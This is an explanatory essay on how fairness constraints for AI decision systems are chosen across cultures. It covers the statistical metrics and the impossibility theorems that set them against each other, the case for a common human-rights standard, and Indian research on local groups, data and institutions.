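# Choosing fairness constraints for AI systems across cultures with different norms

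## What a fairness constraint decides, and how local norms became a problem

A fairness constraint is a condition that an AI system must meet in how it treats people. The word "constraint" comes from optimisation. When a bank trains a model to predict which borrowers will repay, its software searches many possible models for the one with the least costly errors. A constraint removes some of those models from the search, such as every model that approves men at a higher rate than women, and the bank uses the best remaining model. Most fairness constraints are statistical, meaning that they compare rates between groups of people who differ in a characteristic such as gender, race or caste, called the protected attribute.

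Computer scientists proposed many of the best-known fairness conditions during the 2010s, often with American cases in mind, such as credit scores, risk scores for criminal defendants, and employment law. A company that screens job applicants in Mumbai or Osaka can run the same software with the same settings as one in Chicago, and people disagree about whether it should. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how many separate decisions one constraint contains.

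### Where a constraint enters a system

Suppose a firm uses software to score 150 applicants. A fairness constraint states the condition the firm wants to meet, and a fairness intervention is a step it takes to meet that condition. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) sorts interventions by whether they come before, during or after the model is trained.

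The firm can change the data before training, either by giving more weight to past employees from a group it seldom hired or by altering the recorded features so that they carry less information about group membership. Any ordinary learning algorithm can then use the repaired records. But the repair may also remove patterns that predicted performance for good reasons, often with no guarantee about how much accuracy will be lost. Alternatively, the firm can change the training by adding a penalty that grows with the gap between groups. Training then optimizes for accuracy and fairness together, which typically gives the best trade-off between the two, though each such method works only for particular kinds of model.

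A firm that bought its software may be able to do neither, but it can still move the decision threshold, the score above which an applicant gets an offer. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to do this with the smallest loss of accuracy. The firm leaves the trained model unchanged and uses past data on scores, groups and outcomes to set a separate threshold for each group so that the chosen rates match. For some constraints, it must also decide at random, with set odds, which applicants between two cut-offs get an offer. If the firm can't change the threshold either, it can rearrange the final output, for example by moving people up or down a shortlist.

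Whoever applies separate thresholds must know each applicant's group when making the decision, and some countries legally restrict recording that information.

### The metrics

In the formulas below, $\hat{Y}=1$ means that an applicant gets a place, $Y=1$ means that the applicant is in fact qualified, and $G$ is the applicant's group, A or B. The formulas follow *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024), which uses plainer names for four metrics to explain them to members of the public.

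Quantitative parity, their "equal number", requires the same number of people from each group, however large the groups are:

$$|\{\hat{Y}=1,\ G=A\}| = |\{\hat{Y}=1,\ G=B\}|$$

Technical papers seldom discuss it. Sasaki and colleagues included it because it resembles what many affirmative action programmes do.

Demographic parity ("equal ratio") requires the same rate of selection in each group, so that a group with twice the applicants gets twice the places:

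$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

Neither formula contains $Y$, so a firm can check both conditions on the day of the decision, before anyone knows who will be good at the job. This omission is also the standard complaint against them. Hardt and colleagues, building on an argument by Cynthia Dwork and others, pointed out that a firm could choose carefully among one group's applicants and carelessly among the other's, and still satisfy demographic parity as long as it selected the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their share of qualified people.

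Their replacement looks only at people who deserve the good outcome. Equal opportunity requires the same rate of selection among the qualified members of each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1,\ G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1,\ G=B)$$

Equalized odds adds the same demand for the unqualified:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0,\ G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0,\ G=B)$$

The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom the firm selects, and the false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom it turns away. Equalized odds means that each of these rates is the same in both groups.

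The disparate impact ratio turns demographic parity into a measurement. It divides one group's selection rate by the other's:

$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A)}$$

A value of 1 means perfect demographic parity. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment practice, a value below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Another family of constraints concerns how reliably a score or a selection indicates that someone is qualified, rather than how the system treats qualified people. A score is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the same fraction are qualified in every group. Predictive parity applies only to people above the threshold, and requires that the same fraction of those selected be qualified in every group.

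Some constraints don't refer to groups. Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. Ferrara writes this as $D(M(x),M(y)) \le d(x,y)$, meaning that the distance $D$ between two people's outcomes may not exceed the distance $d$ between the people. What the constraint requires therefore depends on $d$, which no formula supplies. For example, two applicants with different marks from very unequal schools may be close or far apart, depending on what one thinks the marks measure.

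*Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of published fairness definitions at more than 21. The group metrics above are enough to show the problem.

### One pool of applicants

The firm has 30 places. Group A has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and Group B has 50 applicants, 10 of them qualified. We assume for now that the firm can recognise qualified applicants and always takes them first.

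| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | A's qualified applicants who get a place | B's qualified applicants who get a place | B's selection rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative parity | 15 | 15 | 30% | 100% | 2.0 |
| Demographic parity | 20 | 10 | 40% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Equal opportunity | 25 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.4 |

Under quantitative parity, group B has only ten qualified applicants for its share of the jobs, so five jobs go to unqualified people while 35 qualified members of group A are rejected. Demographic parity fills every job with a qualified person, but a qualified applicant from group B is certain to get a job while one from group A has a two-in-five chance. Equal opportunity gives every qualified applicant the same one-in-two chance. It also meets equalized odds here, because no unqualified person from either group gets a job. Under it, group B makes up a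 third of the applicants but gets a sixth of the jobs.

The last column shows that the rules conflict. Selecting only qualified people, in equal shares from each group, produces a disparate impact ratio of 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's minimum of 0.8. Quantitative parity fails the same test in the opposite direction, because group A's selection rate is then half of group B's. A rejected applicant from either group could use a formula from the literature to show that the firm had been unfair.

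The table also doesn't show why half of group A and only a fifth of group B are qualified. The cause might be schooling, who heard about the job, or how "qualified" is defined. In the hiring scenario that Sasaki and colleagues gave respondents, a qualified candidate achieves high sales after a year in the job, a measure that would already reflect customers' attitudes toward saleswomen. Equal opportunity takes the label "qualified" as given. Hardt and colleagues acknowledged this limit and proved a version of it. Two situations can have different causes, and people can judge one fairer than the other, even though both produce exactly the same statistics on predictions, groups and outcomes. Telling them apart therefore requires knowledge of the society in question, because no test based only on those statistics can do it.

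### Why someone has to choose

Real firms cannot recognise qualified applicants with certainty, and their errors create a further conflict between the metrics. Say the firm again takes 25 people from group A and five from group B, but now only 20 of the 25 and four of the five are qualified. Predictive parity holds, because four fifths of the people selected from each group are qualified. Equal opportunity also holds, because 40% of the qualified applicants in each group are selected. But equalized odds fails, because an unqualified member of group A had four times the chance of being selected as an unqualified member of group B. The firm took five of group A's 50 unqualified applicants (10%) and only one of group B's 40 (2.5%).

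The firm could try to repair that by also accepting 10% of the unqualified applicants from group B. It would then select four unqualified applicants alongside the four qualified ones, which would require three extra places. But this would move the inequality to another metric, because only half of the people selected from group B would be qualified, compared with four fifths in group A. A manager who knew this would have a reason to trust the new recruits from group B less.

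Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is arithmetic and that no cleverer selector will escape it. If $p$ is the share of a group that is truly positive (its base rate), $PPV$ the share of true positives among those selected, and $FPR$ and $FNR$ the two error rates, then

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

In the example, $p/(1-p)$ is 1 for group A and one quarter for group B. If the other two factors are equal across the groups, group A's false positive rate must be four times group B's.

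Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on the likelihood that they will reoffend. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, since similar shares of the black and white defendants rated high-risk did reoffend. Both findings were correct. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova showed that with base rates that far apart, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates, wherever the high-risk cut-off is set.

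Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a more general result at about the same time. They considered three conditions, which were calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for people who are truly positive, and equal average scores for people who are truly negative. They proved that all three can hold together only if prediction is perfect, as in the table above, or the groups have equal base rates. Even approximate versions of the three conditions require one of those situations to hold approximately. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to judges and personnel officers as well as to software.

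The theorems don't rank the fairness conditions, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend how to settle a conflict between them. The severity of the conflict also varies. In Chouldechova's equation, the forced gap in error rates shrinks as the base rates approach each other, so the same pair of metrics may clash badly over one protected attribute in one country and hardly at all over another attribute elsewhere. The purpose of a decision matters too. Chouldechova thought equal selection rates suit employment and admissions, where the law may require them, but found them hard to justify for predicting crime. She called fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. If she is right, a designer can use the mathematics to work out the trade-offs of a choice but needs other grounds for making it.

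### Four choices inside one constraint

A working fairness constraint involves at least three choices besides the metric, which gets most of the attention. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) catalogues many more choices and assumptions behind decisions based on predictions, which people often make without stating them. These four are enough to locate the disagreements between countries.

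Somebody has to decide which groups a fairness constraint covers. A formula with $G$ in it applies equally well to race, caste, region or handedness, but it protects only people whose group is identified in the data. Recording the groups can be impossible. Sasaki and colleagues asked their respondents in China, Japan and the United States about ethnicity but dropped the question in France for legal reasons. Such restrictions make it hard to test for demographic parity across ethnic groups.

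The designer then chooses a metric, and after that how large a gap to tolerate, since exact equality almost never occurs. In the example, a four-fifths rule applied in both directions would accept only nine, ten or eleven places for group B. Four fifths has no special mathematical significance, and the rule's future is uncertain even in the US, where it originated. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, had projected final action for November 2026 on rescinding its part of the guidelines behind the rule, according to the National Law Review. A fixed limit is also unreliable for small groups. One more hire changes group B's selection rate by two percentage points and group A's by one, but in a group of a dozen it changes the rate by more than eight. Ferrara argues that fixed limits raise false alarms in small groups and miss real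 disparities in large ones, and would replace them with statistical tests that account for group size.

The remaining choice is the remedy. Two societies might agree that group B is owed ten places out of 30 and still disagree about how it may get them. One might reserve the places, while another might allow wider advertising or better data and forbid any use of group membership in the decision itself, which would rule out Hardt's separate thresholds. Legal opinion on this can change within a single country. In June 2026 the EEOC withdrew affirmative action guidelines that had stood since 1979, and employers can no longer defend a programme by saying they relied on them in good faith, as the law firm Venable explains in *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

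These choices are largely independent. Two countries can use the same metric for different groups, or agree on the groups and disagree about quotas. The phrase "local fairness" does not distinguish among the four choices, so anyone who claims that a constraint does not fit a country should say which choice is the problem.

### How India put local norms on the agenda

The work on trade-offs established that someone must choose, but it barely addressed who. For some years researchers rarely asked that question across borders, because most research took Western groups, data and ideas of justice for granted. *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, 2022) made it a research problem for India. The five researchers, all at Google, set out what fairness work there would have to cover in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They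 built on interviews that Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues had held with 36 experts on Indian society and technology.

Two of the three parts of their agenda concern social disparities and technical gaps. Among the social disparities, caste and India's regional ethnic identities have no real counterpart in the usual Western lists. Gender, religion and disability are on those lists but take a different form in India, where Christians, for instance, are a minority of 2.3%. On the technical side, India has hundreds of languages and thousands of dialects, and language software works far better in some than in others. Whole communities with low literacy or little internet access may also be missing from the text that models learn from. The researchers found biases along Indian social lines when they tested existing models on English text, but they did not measure the gaps between languages.

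Their third part was value alignment, which meant fitting fairness interventions to Indian values, norms and law. In discussing it, they used the term value imposition. Anyone who tries to make a system fair has to decide what fairness means and, in their phrase, "how fair is fair enough". *Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* (2022), a companion position paper, describes more exactly how the imposition happens. Researchers rarely state their answers and assume that everyone shares them, so the values of the place where they work pass into systems for people who may hold others. In Bhatt and colleagues' account, the usual answers come from Western traditions such as egalitarianism, consequentialism and John Rawls's theory of how a just society distributes its goods, whereas Indian thinking about fairness starts from the duty to make up for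 historical deprivation, as the country does by reserving places in education and public employment.

Value imposition in this sense can happen at any of the four choices. A default list of groups that includes race but omits caste applies categories drawn from one society's history to another society, whichever metric is used. Imposition also differs from error, because even if an imported constraint turned out to be the best one available for a country, people there could still object that they had no say in it.

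This third part of the agenda is thinly developed. There are experiments on the biases in models, but the very broad claim about values has only a couple of paragraphs and some references. The same researchers describe India as a pluralistic nation of 1.4 billion people, so it is doubtful that India has a single philosophy of fairness. Brahmins may disagree with Dalits, and courts with village councils. A local norm may mean what a community believes, what its institutions do or what its law requires. The two papers also differ on how much weight such a norm should carry. The longer one says interventions should conform to India's established measures, while the shorter one says research should consider how interventions work in the context of those measures. The first approach would give the decision to existing institutions, while the second leaves it with a better-informed designer.

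Three positions have since emerged on how to choose a fairness constraint for a society other than one's own. Defenders of a common standard would keep the same protections and tests everywhere, so that a person's claim to fair treatment does not depend on where the system runs. Others would rebuild fairness from local groups and institutions, starting with the people a society has held back and the remedies it already accepts. A third group would have designers first elicit what the people affected by the system consider fair, in a form precise enough to guide the choice.

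## The case for a common standard everywhere

People who argue for one set of fairness values in every country mostly accept the complaint about imposing values. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran helped write the Indian research agenda with Bhatt, and in the same year he led a proposal for a common standard. He and his co-authors argue that some protections already have support across most of the world, and that a job applicant in Mumbai should be able to claim them against a computer system on the same terms as one in Chicago. They do not want to export American employment law.

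### How to select values fairly

The philosophical groundwork comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), in which Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks which principles an AI system should follow when the people who live with it hold different moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks it unlikely that any existing moral theory is the whole truth and could simply be built into an AI system, since each of the main Western ones either gives very counterintuitive answers in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory couldn't prove it to everyone else. People who reason in good faith still disagree about how to live, which Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one such set of beliefs into a powerful technology would force it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose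 principles, and considers three.

One way to find a common standard is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles for a particular subject while keeping their own reasons for them. For example, a Muslim and a secular socialist might both oppose hiring by ancestry without having to accept each other's arguments.

Each country could look for this consensus at home and hold AI systems to its own public idea of justice. Gabriel finds that appealing, and notes that Americans already do it when they criticise parole algorithms for departing from their criminal justice system's notions of fairness. But he gives three reasons why it can't be enough. Some societies widely support oppressive practices, and governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how AI treats the people in it. Decent societies also come into conflict over their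 different moral beliefs, and separate national standards could extend those conflicts to AI. Finally, advanced AI may be hard to divide by country, much as the internet's basic protocols still shape its use even where governments have tried to localise it.

The last reason is weakest for the systems discussed here, because a firm that screens job applicants can easily set a different decision threshold in each country. It is stronger for a general-purpose language model that one company trains once and offers everywhere. The point about who governs a territory applies to both kinds of system. It also means that the objection to imposing values applies to local standards too, because a government can impose values on its own minorities just as a foreign software company can.

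Gabriel's second route is the veil of ignorance, Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects them to want safe AI and to forbid actions that benefit nobody. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On a strong version of that principle, AI would have to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off people in the world. Some experimental evidence supports this. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that participants behind a veil of ignorance were more likely to choose an AI that helped the most disadvantaged.

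Someone behind the veil of ignorance, though, couldn't choose a rule for the 150 applicants without more facts. Quantitative parity, demographic parity and equal opportunity all fill 30 places, so a person who didn't know which applicant they would be would have a one-in-five chance of a job under each rule. To prefer one rule, they would have to know how groups A and B fare in the rest of life.

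The remaining route is social choice, which combines individual views by a formula or a vote. Gabriel doubts the formulas because people's preferences are often inconsistent, and because Kenneth Arrow and his successors proved that every method of combining preferences into a consistent ranking violates some mild condition of reasonableness. He is more favorable to voting, which can make a principle legitimate as well as justified. Those who would first ask the people affected have taken up voting. Gabriel doesn't choose among the three routes and thinks they could work together.

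### Human rights as the shared content

If there is a worldwide overlapping consensus, its content has to be identified. Gabriel thought human rights were the most promising candidate, and two years later he joined Prabhakaran, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru in arguing for them at length. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran et al., 2022) distinguishes three things that people mean by human rights.

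Human rights are moral claims that everyone has from birth and that create duties for others. The philosopher Henry Shue described them as justified demands that society guarantee people certain goods, such as physical security, against standard threats. Human rights are also a body of law. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, from a draft by a committee whose members came from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India as well as the Western powers. Many newly independent states helped draft the two binding covenants that followed in 1966. Human rights are a social movement as well, and its members have fought for the rights of women, indigenous peoples and disabled people, often against their own governments.

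The moral claims make a standard valid across borders. The law helps establish who owes what to whom, and under UN principles on business dating from 2011, companies should find and reduce the risks their work poses to human rights. The movement supplies a vocabulary that is already common among campaigners but rare in computer science. Prabhakaran and colleagues searched 138 papers and abstracts from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of a leading conference on algorithmic fairness and found one research paper and two tutorials that engaged with human rights scholarship. By contrast, three of the five sets of AI principles that civil society groups had drafted were explicitly based on human rights.

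As evidence that the consensus is real, they cite the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. They also point to people who have claimed these rights for themselves, from indigenous movements to the protesters of the Arab Spring. Neither kind of evidence is a survey of what people believe. Finding a justification for human rights in Confucian thought shows that a Confucian can accept them, not that most do. The protest movements are better evidence that demand for rights isn't confined to the West, but the protesters may have no settled view on hiring software.

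The evidence is probably good enough to support a common standard for the right that matters most here, freedom from discrimination. Gabriel observed that negative rights, which forbid harming people in certain ways, have much wider support than positive rights to goods and services. Prabhakaran and colleagues count freedom from discrimination as a negative right.

Prabhakaran and colleagues expected several objections. One, made by Marxist critics and more recently by the historian Samuel Moyn, is that human rights leave out collective goods and the distribution of wealth. Prabhakaran and colleagues largely agree. They argue only that rights cover a set of especially important claims, which they call a "morality of the depths", borrowing Shue's phrase.

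Cultural relativists object that one society may properly treat as lawful what another condemns as a violation. Defenders of a common standard reply with the political scientist Jack Donnelly's argument that rights are universal in a relative sense. He sees them as a minimal response to values that most cultures share and to the dangers that modern institutions pose to human dignity. His argument suits AI rather well, because a company that rejects applicants by computer is much the same kind of institution in Osaka as in Chicago. The reply also leaves room for local detail, since Prabhakaran and colleagues describe rights as a baseline on which communities can build.

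The third charge is imperialism. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that Western governments and organisations have sometimes used human rights as a political weapon, and that the doctrine is still associated with that history. But colonised peoples also used the language of human rights against their colonisers, and the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink has documented how much people from the global South did to demand international protection and build the institutions for it. This answers the objection that rights belong to the West, but it leaves open which engineers, in which city, will decide what "non-discrimination" means in a piece of software.

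### Comparison, audit and protection

A common standard also has practical uses, such as making differences visible. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right from the Universal Declaration for the sake of something else, such as public safety. They put the scenarios to eleven language models in eight languages and scored the answers from 1 (strongly rejecting the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorsing it). Most models' answers were markedly more accepting of restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had the widest gap, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

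The researchers used machine translation and had another language model grade the answers, which may account for some of the gap, although the scenarios kept their meaning when translated back into English. Still, a Hindi speaker who asked one of these models about a curfew could not have known that a Spanish speaker was getting a different answer. Separate tests for each country, each with its own standard for a good answer, would not have shown the difference either.

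Auditors also worry that a company allowed to choose its own definition of fairness in each country could pick one that its software already meets. The firm that gives 25 places to group A and 5 to group B could report equal opportunity in Mumbai, and a firm that gives 20 to group A and 10 to group B could report demographic parity in Osaka. Both reports would be true, but nobody could compare them.

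A common standard can also help people whose own state won't protect them. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that much fairness research took its categories from American civil rights law, and so gave far more attention to race and gender than to religion or language, which have equal standing in human rights law. Any single country's law can have similar gaps, some of them deliberate. An international list of protected grounds gives the excluded people, and people outside the country, a standard for judging its laws. Whether such a minimum may overrule an unjust local norm is a separate dispute.

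The argument from comparison supports common measurement better than it supports a common constraint. An auditor can calculate the disparate impact ratio in every country even if the required ratio isn't the same everywhere. A ratio of 0.4 may come from biased software in one country and from unequal schools in another, and these problems would need different responses. Measurement alone is a weaker answer to the argument from protection, because an excluded group needs someone to act on the numbers.

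### Fairness in the UNESCO and OECD texts

Governments have already agreed on common statements about fair AI. The broadest is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). By UNESCO's count, 193 member states adopted it by acclamation in November 2021. Under the Recommendation, everyone involved in AI should "promote social justice and safeguard fairness and non-discrimination of any kind" and make all reasonable efforts to avoid discriminatory or biased results. People wronged by an algorithm should have an effective remedy. The grounds of discrimination it lists go well beyond the usual American ones and include language, descent, social origin and the economic or social condition of a person's birth. That wording seems broad enough to cover caste, though the list doesn't name it.

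The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024) comes from an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, though other countries may sign up to it. The document lists fairness among many values, between diversity and social justice, without defining it. The OECD also wants governments to promote global technical standards for trustworthy AI. Those standards would be a natural place to set a fairness metric, but the OECD doesn't propose one.

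Neither recommendation is legally binding, and the fairness provisions in both specify no metric, permitted gap, or rule for choosing between conflicting metrics. UNESCO expects that its principles will sometimes conflict. In those cases it asks for a "contextual assessment", within the limits of human rights and usually with the participation of the people concerned. The most widely endorsed global text therefore leaves a designer's choice of formula to the local setting.

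Gabriel anticipated this difficulty. He cited a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that the documents converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but disagreed substantially about what the principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in the debate. Gabriel concluded that it might be premature to speak of a consensus until the process was properly intercultural and the principles gave concrete guidance. UNESCO's text goes a long way toward making the process intercultural, at least among governments, but it has done little to make the guidance more concrete.

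People from different cultures may agree more on the core of fairness than on what the word means. In *AI Fairness in Practice*, an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that fairness has many meanings across cultures and translates badly. They nonetheless find considerable agreement that its core is equality and non-discrimination, based on the equal moral status of all human beings. Decades of legal interpretation also make it possible to see how much the principle of non-discrimination would settle in a real case.

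### The right to non-discrimination and the 150 applicants

The 1966 Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids discrimination without defining it. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, defined it in *General comment No. 18* (1989) as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference on a ground such as race, sex, language, religion, social origin or birth that has the purpose or effect of denying people their rights on an equal footing. The ban applies in any field that public authorities regulate, which in most countries includes hiring.

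Suppose that group B is a linguistic minority and that the firm gives all 30 places to group A because its managers dislike the minority. This is discrimination by purpose. Suppose instead that the managers have no such dislike but accept only native speakers of the majority language. Leslie and colleagues give a similar example of indirect discrimination. All 50 qualified members of group A meet the condition, but eight of the ten qualified members of group B don't, although they speak the language fluently. If the firm draws its 30 recruits at random from the 52 people left, group B can expect about one place. Unless the job really needs a native speaker, this selection is discriminatory in effect, whatever the managers intended. A common standard would prohibit both kinds of discrimination in any country, including one whose own law ignored language.

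The three metrics are harder to judge. Under equal opportunity, group A gets 25 places and group B gets five, so group B's selection rate is well under half of group A's. But the UN Human Rights Committee doesn't count a difference as discrimination if its criteria are reasonable and objective and its aim is legitimate. Choosing qualified people for a job would normally meet this test, provided that "qualified" is an objective measure and doesn't just reflect customers' prejudices.

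Demographic parity, which gives 20 places to group A and ten to group B, prefers qualified members of group B to equally qualified members of group A. That would ordinarily look like discrimination against group A. But the Committee says that equality sometimes requires affirmative action, and it accepts that a state may give part of its population preferential treatment for a time, as long as this is needed to correct discrimination in fact. Demographic parity is therefore defensible if group B has few qualified members because the state kept its children out of good schools. Even quantitative parity might be defensible in that case, though a government would find it harder to show that the firm needed to hire five unqualified people. If group B suffered no such discrimination, this justification for preferring its members does not apply.

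Two countries could therefore have identical applicants, apply the same right in good faith and end up with different metrics, because group B came to have so few qualified members in different ways. Hardt and colleagues showed that this history can't be determined from the statistics alone.

The right gives more guidance on which groups to protect than on the other three choices in a constraint. It permits some remedies and sometimes requires one, but it doesn't specify a metric or how large a gap is too large. The Committee expressly lets states decide which measures are appropriate, subject to its review. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) finds similar latitude elsewhere in the human rights framework, arguing from cultural rights and the right to development that nations may choose how to engage in AI governance.

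None of this is unique to human rights. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a principle rarely determines its own application, so anyone who aligns an AI system with stated principles must also judge how to interpret and rank them in particular cases. A defender of the common standard can accept this, because courts have always had to interpret rights and people don't usually conclude that the rights are useless.

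Prabhakaran and colleagues describe respect for human rights as "necessary but not sufficient" for ethical AI, and they call for further research on how rights map onto ideas such as fairness. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel also asks for more than rights. Where egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, he wants its operators to be able to justify it publicly and to produce substantively fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. A designer has to study a country to know who its worst-off are and what they are owed because of how they came to be in that position.

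## The case for building fairness from local groups and institutions

People who favor building fairness locally think this study should come before anyone chooses a constraint, and should include what a job or a loan means to the people competing for it. Their philosophical argument is about what makes any distribution just, and their practical argument comes mostly from India.

### What a job is

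In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people create goods together and give them shared meanings, and that a good's meaning determines the right reasons for distributing it. Reiner (2025), in *Walzer and Justice*, repeats Walzer's example of bread, which can be a staple food, the body of Christ, a symbol of the Sabbath or a way to welcome a guest. Someone can't say who should get a loaf without knowing which of these it is.

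Walzer thought that in a modern society, medical care should go to the sick and public office to people suited to it. Affection is a good reason to marry someone but not to appoint them to office. He accepted that some people will have more of a particular good than others. He thought injustice begins when people use one good to get another that has nothing to do with it, as when the rich buy public office. He said a society that prevents this has "complex equality".

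Walzer's argument counts against using one fairness metric for everything, even within a single country, although he wasn't writing about software. For example, a hospital ranking patients and a ministry hiring clerks distribute different goods. Chouldechova drew a similar distinction between employment and crime prediction.

Someone still has to work out what a good means to a society. Walzer explained how in a July 1983 letter to The New York Review of Books, replying to a critical review by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. He wanted social critics to look for the principles behind a society's history and institutions, as a judge with a hard case looks for the principles behind existing laws. This is different from taking a poll, and the result may condemn what the society does now. He argued that Americans value medical care highly and already pay for some people's treatment out of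 common funds, so their own commitments require them to distribute it more equally.

Walzer also wrote in the letter that Americans connect office with talent and performance, "though not very strictly", which leaves a selection committee some freedom, but not complete freedom, in filling a job. He saw the American quarrel over quotas as a disagreement among people who share this understanding. On that reading, a Chicago manager who favours equal opportunity and one who favours demographic parity are interpreting the same idea of a job. The same method could support reserving government posts for certain castes in a country where those posts also carry a share of public power and those castes went without that power for centuries.

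Walzer recognised that some societies contain radically different traditions. Their members may have to work out a political compromise, and he thought his theory gave them grounds to reject a distribution that was imposed on them rather than negotiated. This supports the complaint about value imposition, since software companies choose default settings without negotiating them with the people affected.

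*Society against societies*, an essay on criticism across cultures, quotes Walzer's view that a society is just if its people live in a way "faithful to the shared understandings" of its members. Critics from Dworkin onwards have doubted that divided societies have such understandings, and caste is the example they stress most. Walzer's theory also starts from the goods being distributed, whereas someone designing a fairness constraint needs to know about groups and data as well.

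### Thirty-six experts on India

In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) studied those groups and data. The five researchers, including Prabhakaran, all worked at Google. They held hour-long video interviews with 36 people, including 11 computer scientists, nine activists and six specialists in law and public policy. Each interviewee had spent ten to 30 years working with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. The team also used news reports, policy documents and community media to analyse AI systems and policies in India from 2009 onwards. They date Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, to that year.

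Their first finding was that Indian data is often unreliable. Fairness metrics rely on each record describing one person, but in India records often don't. Women borrow phones from relatives. When a surveyor calls, the male head of the household may answer on a woman's behalf, and the surveyor records the answers as hers. One interviewee had studied women who expected credit scoring to be biased against women, so they took out loans in the names of male relatives and repaid them. If the lender checked its records for equal opportunity, it would count these women as men who repaid. The group variable $G$ would be wrong for some of the people the constraint was supposed to protect.

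Other people are missing from the data entirely. About half of India's population had no internet access at the time, and most of them were women, villagers or Adivasis, the country's indigenous peoples. Those who are online also shape the data about those who aren't. Many interviewees worried about apps that collect reports of unsafe places and share them with the police. Middle-class users tended to mark slums and Muslim and Dalit neighbourhoods as unsafe, which could bring heavier policing there. (Dalits are the communities at the bottom of the caste order.)

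Even the clues to someone's social position change from place to place. One computer scientist remarked that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but in a village the owner of one is the richest person there. Indian postcodes often contain both slums and expensive houses, so they reveal less about residents than American ones do.

The second finding was a double standard among developers. Several interviewees said that companies and the state treated Indians as "petri dishes" for intrusive or poorly made systems, and that people had nowhere to complain. One described a blind passenger who wanted to pay for a ride electronically. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger had no way to report it. Local officials had often helped poor people resolve problems with public services, but automated systems removed them from the process. Cities including Panchkula and Nagpur gave Dalit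 sanitation workers trackers with cameras and microphones, and some women avoided the toilet for fear of being filmed. According to several interviewees, most Indian AI engineers are men from privileged castes and classes who have rarely faced discrimination.

The third finding was uncritical enthusiasm for AI. Officials saw automation as a cure for old inefficiencies, and often adopted it before it worked. Delhi's police used a facial recognition service that reportedly couldn't tell boys from girls. A few interviewees recalled that one such system was justified first as a way to find criminals, then as a way to find missing children, before police used it to arrest protesters. Indian technology journalists mostly covered launches and investments, and outsiders could seldom get the data needed to examine a system.

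### Why changing the model may not be enough

Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that adapting only the model's fairness to local conditions can be "window dressing". Suppose an Indian lender adds caste to its protected attributes and equalises its error rates across castes. Families without a phone still can't apply, a rejected borrower still has nobody to appeal to, and no journalist or researcher can check the lender's figures.

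The researchers compare this with facial recognition in the United States, where critics won bans and moratoria. Those critics had public datasets, freedom of information laws, an active press, companies that responded to complaints about bias, and officials who understood the technology. A formula that seems to work in Chicago may depend on this support. The researchers therefore want communities to help define the problems and say what they expect of a fair system. As well as changes to the data and the model, they want courts, journalists and campaigners who can hold the system's makers to account.

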